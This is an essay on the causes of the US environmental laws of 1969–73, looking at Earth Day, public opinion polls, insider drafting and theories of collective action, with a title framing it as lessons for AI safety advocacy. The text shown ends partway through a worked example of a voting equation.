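# Why Congress Passed the Environmental Laws of 1970: Mass Mobilization, Insiders, and What the Case Implies for AI Safety Advocacy

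## What Congress passed between 1969 and 1973

Between 1969 and 1973, Congress passed four laws that changed what the federal government does about pollution and wildlife: the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, a 1972 rewrite of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act now usually called the Clean Water Act, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998), treats these years as a watershed because each of the four broke with earlier federal law and the air and water statutes imposed heavy compliance costs on American industry. Even so, very few members of Congress voted against them.

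Scholars disagree about why this happened. The timing only partly supports crediting the crowds at the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of teach-ins and rallies held on 22 April 1970, midway through this run of laws. President Richard Nixon had signed NEPA almost four months earlier. The Clean Air Act Amendments came eight months after Earth Day, but from a Congress that had been legislating on air pollution since 1955. The disagreement matters today to people who campaign in public on AI safety. They also want Congress to impose costs on a rich industry to benefit a scattered public, and they would like to know whether crowds can bring that about.

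### Federal pollution law before 1969

Congress passed its first general water pollution law in 1948 and its first air pollution law in 1955. Both did little more than pay for research and assistance to states and cities, which legislators regarded as the proper authorities on public health.

Cities had trouble regulating pollution. Gary, Indiana, had no air pollution ordinance until 1962 because U.S. Steel had founded the town and the town still depended on the company. U.S. Steel barely needed to lobby, since officials already feared that it would move production to a mill with laxer rules. *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a federal study of how environmental policy grew, published by the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, retells the case from the political scientist Matthew Crenson's research. It also quotes a Chamber of Commerce member who explained that steelmakers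 liked local pollution rules "because that's where we can get at it."

In the 1960s Congress went further, in four laws that matter here:

- The Clean Air Act of 1963 authorised the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to publish air quality criteria, which bound nobody, and to intervene where a state could not deal with its own pollution.
- The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 gave the same official power to set "practicable" emission limits for new cars. HEW settled on the limits for 1968 models that California had already chosen for 1967 models.
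- The Water Quality Act of 1965 left each state to set standards for its interstate waters. Federal standards were the fallback if a state had not even filed a letter of intent after a year.
- The Air Quality Act of 1967 had HEW designate control regions and publish criteria, while the states wrote the actual standards and the plans for meeting them.

Enforcement was the weak point. It relied on a procedure called the conference, which Congress created for water pollution in 1956 and later extended to air. HEW officials met with the responsible state agencies and made recommendations. If six months passed without action, the Secretary could call a public hearing, which produced more recommendations and gave the polluter at least six more months. Only then could HEW ask the Justice Department to sue. A suit therefore took at least a year to reach court, and under the 1956 law it also required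 the state's consent. Congress relaxed the consent rule in 1961, but only for pollution that harmed people in another state, and federal officials had to prove the harm.

The Public Health Service, the branch of HEW that would have handled enforcement, did not want the work either. According to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, the Service saw itself as a research body and worried that enforcement would harm its good relations with state agencies.

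The 1967 act was weaker than President Lyndon Johnson's proposal, which included national emission standards for major industries. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Maine Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution, thought such standards should be left to the states. Jennings Randolph of West Virginia, a coal state, chaired the full committee and inserted a requirement that HEW reconsider its criteria for sulfur oxides, which burning coal gives off. By 1970 only 21 states had submitted plans under the act, and federal officials had approved none of them.

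These laws were weak, but Congress built on them in 1970. Ahlers (2015), in *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, argues that scholars have dismissed them too quickly, and that the modern air law grew out of fifteen years of plodding legislative work. The 1970 text gives him some support, since Congress kept the control regions that HEW had already designated, the criteria and the state plans. The House passed the 1967 act 362–0, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Since a pollution bill could pass unanimously two and a half years before Earth Day, the lopsided votes of 1970 are poor evidence that Earth Day produced them.

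### The National Environmental Policy Act

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), or NEPA, is five pages long and imposes duties on federal agencies but not on private companies. It first declares a national policy of keeping "man and nature" in "productive harmony". Such a declaration changes little by itself, but an action-forcing provision, a clause that makes agencies do something specific, gave it effect.

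Whenever an agency proposes legislation or another major action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement, known as an environmental impact statement. It must cover the proposal's environmental impact, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses of the environment and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. Before writing it, the official must consult other federal agencies with relevant authority or expertise. The statement and those agencies' comments then go to the president and the public. The text does not forbid damaging projects, so an agency could describe the damage in full and then proceed.

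The act also set up a three-member Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president, with a budget of at most $300,000 for its first year.

Members of both chambers introduced bills for the National Environmental Policy Act in February 1969. The Senate passed its version on 10 July by voice vote, so no count exists, although Ballotpedia's *National Environmental Policy Act* lists the result as unanimous. The House passed its version on 23 September by 372 to 15. A conference committee reconciled the two versions and reported on 17 December, and both chambers approved the result within a week. Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations found that the bill had attracted little public interest or lobbying, and that most disputes over it were between members of Congress protecting their committees' jurisdiction.

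### The Clean Air Act Amendments and the EPA

The *Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (1970) gave a federal Administrator the job of setting air quality standards, which the 1967 law had left to the states, and set a deadline for each step. He had 30 days to propose national standards for the pollutants that HEW had already studied, and another 90 days to make them final. The "primary" standards had to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the clause that defines them does not mention cost. Each state then had nine months to submit a plan, and the Administrator had four months to accept or reject it. An accepted plan had to bring the air up to the primary standards within three years, though a governor could ask for up to two more. If a state submitted no plan, or failed to fix a bad one, the Administrator had to write one himself. Without extensions, the schedule required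 the whole country to meet the primary standards about four and a half years after the signing.

The amendments required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The technology to meet these limits did not exist when Congress wrote them. Manufacturers could apply for a single one-year delay, and a company that sold non-complying cars risked a penalty of up to $10,000 per car. The amendments also created the citizen suit, which lets private persons sue polluters or agencies to enforce a statute.

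The House passed its clean air bill on 10 June 1970, by 375 to 1 in Voteview's count. The Senate passed a much tougher version on 22 September by 73 to 0 (*Congressional Record*, 1970). The conference committee stayed close to the Senate's text, and Nixon signed the final bill on 31 December.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened on 2 December 1970. Nixon created it through a reorganisation plan rather than a statute, although people often assume that NEPA created it because the initials look alike. Such plans let a president move offices around unless either chamber of Congress voted against them. This one gathered the water pollution office from the Interior Department, the air pollution office from HEW, pesticide registration from the Agriculture Department and part of radiation protection from the Atomic Energy Commission.

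### The 1972 water amendments

The water law was even more ambitious, and it was the only one of the four enacted against the president's wishes. Congress set national goals of making water clean enough for fish, wildlife and recreation by 1983 and ending all discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. The Senate's bill had made the 1985 target national policy, but the House had it reduced to a goal.

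The law backed these goals with firmer requirements. Industrial polluters had to install the "best practicable" control technology by 1977 and the "best available" technology by 1983. Anyone discharging waste needed a permit, and the EPA could veto permits that states issued. Citizens could sue if a polluter had harmed them personally. Congress authorised $24.7 billion over three years to carry out the law, mostly for sewage treatment plants, compared with the $6 billion Nixon had proposed.

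The Senate passed its version of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments 86–0 in November 1971. The House accepted the conference version on 4 October 1972 by 366 to 11, according to Voteview, and the Senate agreed the same day. Congress then delayed its adjournment so that Nixon could not kill the bill by leaving it unsigned after members had gone home. He vetoed it on 17 October. In *Veto of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972* (1972), Nixon said that he wanted clean water too, but objected to "extreme and needless overspending".

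Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber. According to Voteview, the Senate voted 52–12 to override on 17 October, and the House voted 247–23 the next day. Many members had already left, with an election three weeks away. The *1972 Scorecard Vote* from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that grades members of Congress on their environmental votes, lists 167 House members as not voting. According to the scorecard, Nixon later refused to spend most of the money.

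### The Endangered Species Act

The last of the four laws, the Endangered Species Act, requires the government to keep a list of species that are in danger of extinction or likely to be soon. Federal agencies must ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or authorise jeopardises the survival of a listed species, a much stricter rule than NEPA's requirement to write an environmental impact statement. The act also forbids anyone, including private landowners, to kill, capture or harm a listed endangered animal. The Senate passed its bill 92–0 in July 1973, the House approved the final text 355–4 in December, and Nixon signed it on 28 December.

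### The order of events

| Date | Event | Distance from Earth Day |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 February 1969 | Members of the House and Senate introduce the NEPA bills | 14 months before |
| 10 July 1969 | Senate passes NEPA by voice vote | 9 months before |
| 23 September 1969 | House passes NEPA, 372–15 | 7 months before |
| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs NEPA | Almost 4 months before |
| 10 February 1970 | Nixon sends Congress a message on the environment | 10 weeks before |
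| 4 March 1970 | Muskie introduces his first clean air bill of the year | 7 weeks before |
| **22 April 1970** | **First Earth Day** | |
| 10 June 1970 | House passes its clean air bill, 375–1 | 7 weeks after |
| 22 September 1970 | Senate passes its clean air bill, 73–0 | 5 months after |
| 2 December 1970 | EPA opens | 7 months after |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act Amendments | 8 months after |
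| 18 October 1972 | Water amendments become law over Nixon's veto | 2½ years after |
| 28 December 1973 | Nixon signs the Endangered Species Act | 3 years and 8 months after |

### Five candidate causes and three tests

The best-known explanation is mass mobilization, in which large numbers of ordinary people acted in public, through protests, teach-ins, group membership, letters or votes, although each had only a small personal stake in clean air. Another is insider expertise, meaning the influence of the officials, legislative staff, scholars and lawyers who draft and interpret policy. Competition between politicians may instead have driven the laws, since Nixon, Muskie and Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, NEPA's main sponsor, were all thinking about the 1972 presidential election. Some industries wanted federal rules because one national standard was easier to comply with than a different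 one in each state. Environmental law groups, several founded in these years, brought the lawsuits that gave the new statutes much of their force.

These explanations can all be partly right, and their relative importance may differ from law to law. In the lecture *Regulation to the Rescue*, the environmental historian William Cronon points out that many of the environmental laws of the 1960s came before the surge of public concern in 1969–70, and he gives industry politics as much weight as grass-roots protest in explaining them.

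Three tests help sort out the causes: whether each one came before the law, whether it shaped what the law said, and whether the law would probably have passed without it.

Earth Day could not have caused NEPA, because it took place in April 1970, after Congress had passed the law. The timing does not rule out broader public concern, which had been growing, at least over air pollution, since about 1963.

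Muskie's bill of March 1970 was a modest revision of the Air Quality Act of 1967, but the Senate's bill of September went much further, so whatever caused the change acted in those six months. Earth Day fell in that period, but so did several other events that could have pushed Muskie toward a stronger bill.

The last test requires a judgement about what Congress would have done without Earth Day. It would very likely still have passed some clean air law in 1970. An article by Leonard Pardue in the Louisville *Courier-Journal and Times*, which Muskie had printed in the *Congressional Record*, noted that the existing law was about to expire, so Congress had to approve some clean air bill that year. The House had just passed one 375–1. It is unclear whether a law passed without Earth Day would have included the 90 percent cuts and the deadlines.

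## Public concern and the first Earth Day

Americans were worried about pollution well before Earth Day. In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a bestseller about the damage that DDT and other pesticides did to wildlife. Los Angeles had lived with smog since the 1940s, and over Thanksgiving 1966 stagnant air trapped enough pollution over New York City to kill well over a hundred people. In January 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and fouled miles of beaches. That June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland.

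The Cuyahoga fire shows how much depended on the press. It burned for about half an hour, and the river had caught fire several times before without much notice outside Ohio. *Time* magazine covered it that August with a photograph of a far worse fire from 1952. *Orbits of Opinion* (Hornback, 1974), a sociology dissertation on the movement's sympathisers, treated the Santa Barbara spill as the movement's main trigger and dated heavy media coverage from it. The polls suggest that this timing is about right for public attention, but that public concern came several years earlier.

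### What the polls measured

The Opinion Research Corporation, a commercial pollster, ran the longest poll series with constant wording. Its interviewers asked people how serious air pollution was "in this area" compared with other parts of the country, then asked the same about water pollution. Hazel Erskine collected the results in a 1972 review of pollution polls, and Hornback reprinted them. The table gives the share who answered "very serious" or "somewhat serious".

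| Date | Air pollution | Water pollution |
|---|---|---|
| May 1965 | 28% | 35% |
| November 1966 | 48% | 49% |
| November 1967 | 53% | 52% |
| November 1968 | 55% | 58% |
| June 1970 | 69% | 74% |

About two-thirds of the rise for air, and three-fifths of the rise for water, had happened by November 1968, before the Santa Barbara spill and almost a year and a half before Earth Day. The biggest single jump, 20 points on air pollution, came between May 1965 and November 1966. The corporation took no reading between November 1968 and June 1970, so its figures can't separate the effects of the spill, the magazine stories and Earth Day.

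Louis Harris's polls give some evidence that public concern rose before Earth Day. In July 1967, 56 percent of his respondents thought there was at least some air pollution where they lived. In a poll dated 20 April 1970, two days before Earth Day, 70 percent did. The day itself cannot explain that rise, though months of publicity for it might. Harris also asked whether people would pay $15 a year more in taxes for a federal air pollution program. In 1967, 44 percent were willing and 46 percent were not. In April 1970, 54 percent were willing and 34 percent were not.

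The oil industry was also following public opinion. Its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, commissioned a survey in 1967, which Climate Files summarises in *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*. Three-quarters of respondents wanted carmakers to install a pollution control device even if it made cars more expensive, which alarmed the institute.

All these answers show which side people took. A politician also needs to know an issue's salience, meaning how much weight voters give it, and salience rose later and much faster. In January 1969 Gallup told people of claims that pollution, soil erosion and the destruction of wildlife were spoiling the country's natural surroundings, and asked how concerned they were. About 51 percent were deeply concerned and another 35 percent somewhat concerned. A few months earlier, University of Michigan researchers had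 asked a national sample which problems "the government in Washington" should take care of, without offering a list. Only 24 of the 1,557 people, or 1.6 percent, named anything environmental.

The Michigan researchers asked the same question again at the end of 1970, and this time 16.5 percent named an environmental problem, mostly pollution. Hornback trusted this measure more than the others because he thought that by 1970 everyone knew the proper answer to a question that mentioned pollution, so only people who raised the subject unprompted could count as the movement's real audience. That seems right, but even after a tenfold rise in two years, only one person in six did so.

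Another Gallup question falls somewhere between the two kinds. Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and had them choose the three that most needed the government's attention over the next year or two. *Environment an enduring concern*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports that in 1965, 17 percent chose reducing air and water pollution, which put it ninth, just behind highway safety. In late April 1970, 53 percent chose it, which put it second, three points behind crime. Gallup did the second poll in the days after Earth Day, when coverage was at its height, so 53 percent is probably close to a peak. According to the institute, the White House reportedly noticed the results.

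Some groups cared much more than others. In Gallup's January 1969 poll, 62 percent of people with a college education were deeply concerned, compared with 39 percent of those with only a grade-school education. The people who named the environment unprompted in 1970 were younger, richer and better educated than the other respondents. The few who named it in 1968 had been mostly middle-aged, much like the members of the old conservation clubs. Hornback inferred that the movement had found a new public between 1968 and 1970, but the 1968 group included only 24 people, too few to support the inference firmly.

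Hornback also denied that the country ever reached a consensus. The 1970 survey asked respondents to place themselves on a seven-point scale between having the government force industry to stop polluting and letting industry handle the problem its own way. About 13 percent leaned towards industry, and Hornback compared them with the 16.5 percent who had named the environment as a national problem. The comparison is unfair because the opponents were asked directly about pollution, while the supporters had to raise the environment unprompted. On the same scale, 75 percent leaned towards forcing industry to stop, and 52 percent chose the most extreme position on that side.

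In *Public Opinion and Pollution*, the political scientist Fiorina (1973) described mass opinion on pollution as "latent, uncrystallized, uncertain", but thought it still set the limits of what was politically feasible. The poll numbers fit that view. By the spring of 1970, a member of Congress could vote for a strong pollution law with little fear of the voters, and had some reason to act quickly. However, none of these polls included a question about emission limits for 1975 cars.

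### How a senator organised a mass event

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had spent years trying to interest Congress in the environment. In 1969 he read an article on the history of the Vietnam War teach-ins, where students and faculty had met to learn about and debate the war, and decided the model would suit his cause. That September he promised a nationwide environmental teach-in for the following spring. The environmental historian Adam Rome, who wrote the main history of Earth Day, describes what happened next in an essay for the history blog Process.

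Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, advised Nelson to run the event from Washington and to pick the organisers at 40 institutions himself. Nelson declined. He hired a handful of young activists as a national staff and let anyone who wanted to hold an event decide what it would be. Denis Hayes, a student at Harvard's Kennedy School, became the national coordinator. The Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020) explains that the organisers chose 22 April because it suited students. The date fell between winter and final exams, and on a Wednesday, when few students would be away.

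The campuses disappointed the staff at first. In early January 1970 they sent regional organisers to colleges, and within a week or two all the organisers came back saying that activist students did not care about the subject. Hayes recalled in The Daily Climate's *Earth Day 1970* that it was like "running into a brick wall". So the staff went through the letters Nelson's office had received after newspapers reported his speeches. Most came from college-educated women between 25 and 35, with young children, who wanted to know what they could do.

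The staff also thought the name "teach-in" sounded too academic. The advertising writer Julian Koenig gave them a list of alternatives that included "Earth Day", which they first used in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 18 January 1970. Labour unions paid part of the costs, especially the United Auto Workers, whose members built the cars that Congress was about to regulate.

Most of the work happened locally. A few established clubs took the lead in their towns, but most organisers formed a new group. Schoolchildren chose names like SLOP, the Student League Opposing Pollution, while adults usually called their group the "Earth Day Committee". Housewives ran many of the community events, with help from doctors, lawyers, clergy and union members. Birmingham, Alabama, held a Right to Live Week. Rome credits students with leading the effort at most schools and colleges, and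 the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* (2020) reports him saying that teenagers and people in their twenties organised most of the events. The students who rebuffed Hayes's scouts were probably antiwar activists, who already had a cause.

The first Earth Day had more than 12,000 events and over 35,000 speakers, according to KCRW's *The History of Earth Day*. *When Earth Moved* (2013), a review of Rome's book, reports that NBC's "Today" show gave the subject ten hours of airtime. The national staff decided against a central event such as a march on Washington. Congress took the day off, and about two-thirds of its members gave Earth Day speeches.

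Earth Day is an awkward example of outside pressure on Congress. Senator Nelson thought of it, hired the staff and received the letters that told them whom to recruit, and most of the legislators it was meant to impress spoke at its events. Nelson could not have produced 12,000 events by himself, and Rome fairly describes the achievement as combining a senator's authority with the energy of local volunteers. This makes it hard to compare "the crowd" with "the insiders", since part of Congress had helped mobilize the crowd.

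### An event without a list of demands

Nelson wanted new environmental laws, but he did not insist that the teach-ins promote any. In *The Genius of Earth Day*, Rome (2014) considers this one of Nelson's two best decisions, along with the teach-in format itself. Thousands of organisers spent months working out for themselves what counted as an environmental problem and what they would give up to solve it. Rome interviewed dozens of them decades later and found many still working for the cause as campaigners, officials and broadcasters. He concedes that the open format left participants without an agreed agenda, and that not all of them were ready to lobby for antipollution laws. Many could not vote, since the voting age was still 21.

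Rome explains convincingly how Earth Day made lifelong environmentalists. His explanation gives less support for crediting Earth Day with the text of the Clean Air Act. An event without demands can make an issue more salient and persuade politicians that the public wants something done. But it is hard to see how it could have supplied the 90 percent cut in car emissions or the deadlines, which had to come from people drafting the bill.

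Rome supports his argument by comparing 1970 with the twentieth anniversary in 1990, which Hayes also led. Hayes and his colleagues had $3 million, focus groups, a slogan and an advertising coordinator who had created a campaign for Miller Lite beer. More than a million people came to Central Park and 200,000 to the Capitol, and many big cities had far larger turnouts than in 1970. But Hayes has said that the 1990 event had less impact, and Rome blames its top-down organisation, which treated people as recruits for a campaign.

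Two cases can't settle this. Rome concedes that a repeat could never have been as fresh as the original, and by 1990 the federal government already had an EPA and a body of environmental statutes, so there was less left to start. Congress also passed major Clean Air Act amendments in October 1990, though President George H. W. Bush had proposed them the year before. The comparison does show that a bigger crowd did not bring a bigger result.

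### Where the figure of 20 million comes from

Most accounts say that 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy 2023) gives 20 to 25 million, or roughly one American in ten, but cites no count. Rome, a leading authority on the event, writes only that "millions of people took part". Probably no one could have counted the participants, because thousands of separate committees ran events that often lasted a week, and no central office collected attendance.

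School participation gives a rough check on the usual turnout figure. Hungerman and Moorthy cite reports from 1970 that about four in five high school and college students said their school had held an event. The United States had around 23 million such students that year, so some 18 million attended a school that held one. Younger children and adults would add to that total. The usual figure is therefore believable if it counts everyone whose school held an event, including students who only sat through an assembly. It is probably much too high as an estimate of people who chose to take part.

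A 1973 survey gives similar evidence. Interviewers asked 1,308 young adults whether they had ever joined a demonstration, protest march or sit-in, and only 48 of them, under 4 percent, named one in 1970. The two economists note that many people who had picked up litter or listened to a lecture would not have called it a demonstration. This is a reason to be careful with Rome's statement that Earth Day was far bigger than the largest civil rights march or antiwar protest of the 1960s. It may well have been, but travelling to Washington for a march took much more commitment than taking part in Earth Day at school.

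### Rain as a natural experiment

Hungerman and Moorthy looked for lasting effects of the Earth Day events on the places that held them. They give the example of Albion, Michigan, where a college student named Walt Pomeroy led residents in cleaning up a stretch of the Kalamazoo River. The city made the site into a park and opened a recycling centre, and Pomeroy went on to a career in conservation. But a town full of people like Pomeroy might have done all that without Earth Day. Comparing towns that had big events with towns that had small ones would mostly compare places that already cared about the environment with places that cared less.

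They needed something that made Earth Day better or worse for reasons unrelated to local enthusiasm, and they used the weather. Much of the country was dry on 22 April 1970, but nearly every state had some rain, with more in the Northeast and the northern plains. For each county they took the rain that fell that day and subtracted the average for 22 April over the years 1968 to 1990. They then estimated an equation of this form:

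*later outcome = constant + φ × unusual rain + controls + region and year effects + error*

The coefficient φ (phi) measures how much an outcome years later differed for each additional unit of rain on Earth Day. It captures the effect of a spoiled Earth Day only if rain on that date was unrelated to counties' existing characteristics. A test of this condition found no statistically significant relation between rainfall and county characteristics such as income, poverty, schooling and race, taken together.

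They measured three outcomes:

- **Attitudes.** The General Social Survey, a large national survey, asked in its waves from 1977 to 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. They chose it partly because, as the sociologist Riley Dunlap had observed in a 1991 review of environmental polls since 1965, few data allow anyone to follow such opinions over time.
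- **Air quality.** They used annual readings of carbon monoxide, which comes largely from local traffic, for 1970 to 1988. Between 200 and a little over 300 counties had monitors in most years.
- **Infant health.** They used birth records for 1980 to 1988 to find the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities.

The table gives their main estimates of the effect of one standard deviation more rain, about 4 millimetres in the attitude data and 2.5 millimetres in the carbon monoxide data. The p-values come from a stricter version of the equation with extra controls. Each is the chance of seeing an estimate at least that large if rain made no difference.

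| Outcome | Effect of more rain on Earth Day | Standard p-value | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to environmental spending, people under 20 in 1970 | Up 0.08 standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Opposition to environmental spending, all ages | None once they added controls | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Carbon monoxide | Up 0.086 standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Congenital abnormalities | Up 0.13 standard deviations | 0.004 | 0.012 |

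The placebo column is based on the idea that if rain on Earth Day mattered because it spoiled the event, rain on other April days should not predict later outcomes. Hungerman and Moorthy reran the analysis about 500 times, each time using rain from a different April day between 1968 and 1990. They excluded very dry days, Earth Day, and the days on either side of it. The placebo p-value is the share of reruns that gave an effect larger than the real one. For people under 20 in 1970, that share was about 1 to 2 percent. Hungerman and Moorthy also tried 22 April in other years, and only the rain of 1970 consistently predicted later outcomes.

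The result for young people is the most convincing part, though the effect is modest. One extra millimetre of rain on Earth Day reduced a person's later support for environmental spending about as much as growing one year older did. The effect was strongest among people who had been of school age, which fits both an event that happened largely in schools and Rome's argument about a "green generation". The method finds no effect on adults, but it can only detect differences between wet and dry places, and people who followed Earth Day on television would have had the same experience in either.

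The other results need more caution. The carbon monoxide effect was significant at conventional levels in the basic version, but not when they added controls. It appeared only from about 1975, which they suggest is because the schoolchildren of 1970 had begun to drive by then. They calculate that drivers who had been under 20 on Earth Day would have had to cut their emissions by about 30 percent to produce the 1975 difference alone, which is a large change to attribute to one day's dry weather. As they had expected, they found no effect on ozone, sulfur dioxide or other pollutants that travel long distances.

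The birth defects result has the strongest statistics but depends on the longest chain of causes. Ten extra millimetres of rain was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the share of babies with an abnormality, when the normal share was about 1 percent. For Earth Day to explain this, rain must have reduced turnout at the events, lower turnout must have changed how local people behaved for years, and that behaviour must have harmed children born a decade or more later. The study found no reliable effect on birth weight, which one might also expect to suffer.

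The first step in that argument, that rain kept people at home, has weak support. When they tested it with the 1973 survey, 4 millimetres of rain lowered reported participation by a little under one percentage point in most versions of the test, but the effect disappeared in the basic version. With only 48 Earth Day participants in the sample, they call the evidence suggestive.

None of this tests whether Earth Day influenced Congress. The Clean Air Act applied in wet and dry counties alike, so comparing them cannot capture anything Earth Day achieved through federal law. Hungerman and Moorthy accept the usual view that Earth Day helped to bring about the laws, but they take it from earlier writers and say their estimates leave out any national benefits. Hayes praised the research in the University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* for tracking the effect on "policy and attitudes",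 but the outcomes measured were opinions, air and births. Comparing the roll-call votes of members from wet and dry districts would not easily settle the question either, because only one member of either chamber voted against the clean air bills of 1970.

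## How a scattered public could outweigh organised industry

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) implies that a scattered public should have lost to organised industry over clean air. Yet the Senate passed a clean air bill 73–0, apparently doing what voters wanted. Scholars of environmental law have long disagreed about why the laws of 1969–73 passed despite the problem Olson described.

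### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people who want the same thing from government may not band together to get it, although most earlier students of interest groups had assumed they would. Suppose a woman in Los Angeles is deciding whether to give $10 to a campaign for cleaner air. If enough other people contribute, the campaign succeeds and she breathes the cleaner air whether or not she gave. If too few contribute, it fails, and her $10 would not have saved it. Either way, she is better off keeping the money. Everyone else in the city can reason the same way, so the campaign may never start, even if all of them would gladly pay $10 for clean air. This is the collective action problem, and people who leave the work to others are called free riders.

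Olson called a group in this position "latent". A steel company has much more at stake in a pollution law than any one member of the public, perhaps enough to hire a lobbyist even if its rivals contribute nothing. A handful of companies can also agree to share the cost. So a small group with large stakes per member tends to beat a large group with small ones, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

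Pollution law looks like a textbook case of an issue on which organised industry should defeat a scattered public. By that logic, Farber (1992) writes in *Politics and Procedure in Environmental Law*, "there should not be any" environmental legislation. Lazarus (2003), in *A Different Kind of "Republican Moment" in Environmental Law*, adds that pollution is a harder case than most. The people who benefit from a control may live hundreds of miles from the factory or decades in the future, while the company that pays for it is in business now and knows roughly what it will cost.

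The theory was at its height when Congress passed the laws. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler did not foresee the environmental rules that industry opposed. Olson published a second edition of his book the same year. Schroeder notes that its new postscript did not mention the laws, though Olson was writing in College Park, Maryland, a few miles from the Capitol.

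Later research suggests that Olson and Stigler had identified a real pattern. *Organized Interests and the Mechanisms Behind Unequal Representation in Legislatures* cites a 2014 study of nearly 2,000 American policy issues, in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that organised groups, especially business groups, substantially influence policy even after accounting for what average citizens want. The laws of 1969–73 are therefore exceptions that need explaining.

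They do not refute Olson, though. He claimed only that large groups have a harder time organising, other things being equal, and he spent a chapter on how some of them manage it. His main answer was the "selective incentive", a benefit that only contributors get, such as a magazine or the company of other members.

### Wilson's entrepreneurial politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that industry always wins. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that regulated industries "capture" their regulators. In the resulting book, he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

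| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Olson's logic works best in client politics. A port gets a dredged harbour, for example, and no taxpayer loses enough to complain. The air and water laws belong in the top right cell, where a few industries pay for everyone to have cleaner air or water. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a law needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who haven't organised.

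Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, describes how a political entrepreneur can help a scattered public outweigh organised industry. Most voters pay no attention to Congress, but members know that a challenger or a reporter could make them angry about a particular vote. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader exploited this by labelling votes as for or against the consumer. After he had stirred up the public a few times, the label alone was enough to threaten members, so he never had to organise consumers.

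It also helps if the entrepreneur can promise that somebody else will pay. Campaigners against smog could say that millions of people would breathe more easily and that the car industry, which had caused the problem, would pay. Drivers would bear some of the cost through higher car prices, but the oil industry's own survey in 1967 had found most people willing to accept that.

NEPA fits the top right cell badly, because no industry faced a direct bill. Olson's puzzle is mostly about the air and water laws.

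### Farber's republican moment

Wilson's scheme does not explain why voters would respond to the entrepreneur. Farber thought they were acting on principle. He took the idea of a "republican moment" from Pope's *Republican Moments* (1990). In such a moment, many people take part in public life through social movements and voluntary associations, and argue in terms of the common good. The name refers to civic republicanism, a tradition in which good citizens put the public interest above their own, not to the Republican Party.

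Pope says that at times such as the American Revolution, Reconstruction, the New Deal and the 1960s, aroused citizens "disrupt cozy relationships" among politicians, officials and lobbyists. He adds that courts should afterwards read the resulting laws broadly, to protect them once the public is no longer mobilized (abstract reprinted in Legal History Blog, *Pope on the Role of Direct Popular Power in the American Constitutional Order*, 2009).

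Farber wrote that the first Earth Day "looks very much like" such a moment. If he is right, the free-rider problem hardly arises, because people who act from principle don't ask whether their own contribution will be worth the effort. He conceded, however, that public attention never fell to zero between peaks and that smaller peaks followed later events, such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

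Other scholars have taken his side. In *The Politics of Nature*, Purdy (2010) argues that the main environmental and natural resource statutes, from those creating the first national parks to the Clean Water Act, grew out of democratic debate over the value of the natural world.

### Schroeder's self-interested voter

Schroeder's reply was that Farber had given up on self-interest too soon. Joining a group or writing a cheque is one way to influence Congress, but a member who wants to be re-elected cares most about votes, and a large group has plenty of them. So he examined why a self-interested person would bother to "vote environmental". He used an equation that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had published in 1968:

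*R = pb − c + d*

- *R* is the reward from voting. A rational person votes if it is above zero.
- *b* is what she personally gains if her candidate wins.
- *p* is the probability that her single vote decides the election.
- *c* is what voting costs her, mainly time.
- *d* is what she gets from the act of voting itself, whoever wins.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a win for the cleaner-air candidate is worth $150 to a voter, her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, and the time she spends going to the polls is worth $2 to her.

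| Illustrative case | *b* | *pb* | *c* | *d* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $150 | $0.00015 | $2 | $0 | −$1.99985 |
| Clean air becomes twice as valuable | $300 | $0.00030 | $2 | $0 | −$1.99970 |
| Voting itself becomes worth $3 | $150 | $0.00015 | $2 | $3 | +$1.00015 |

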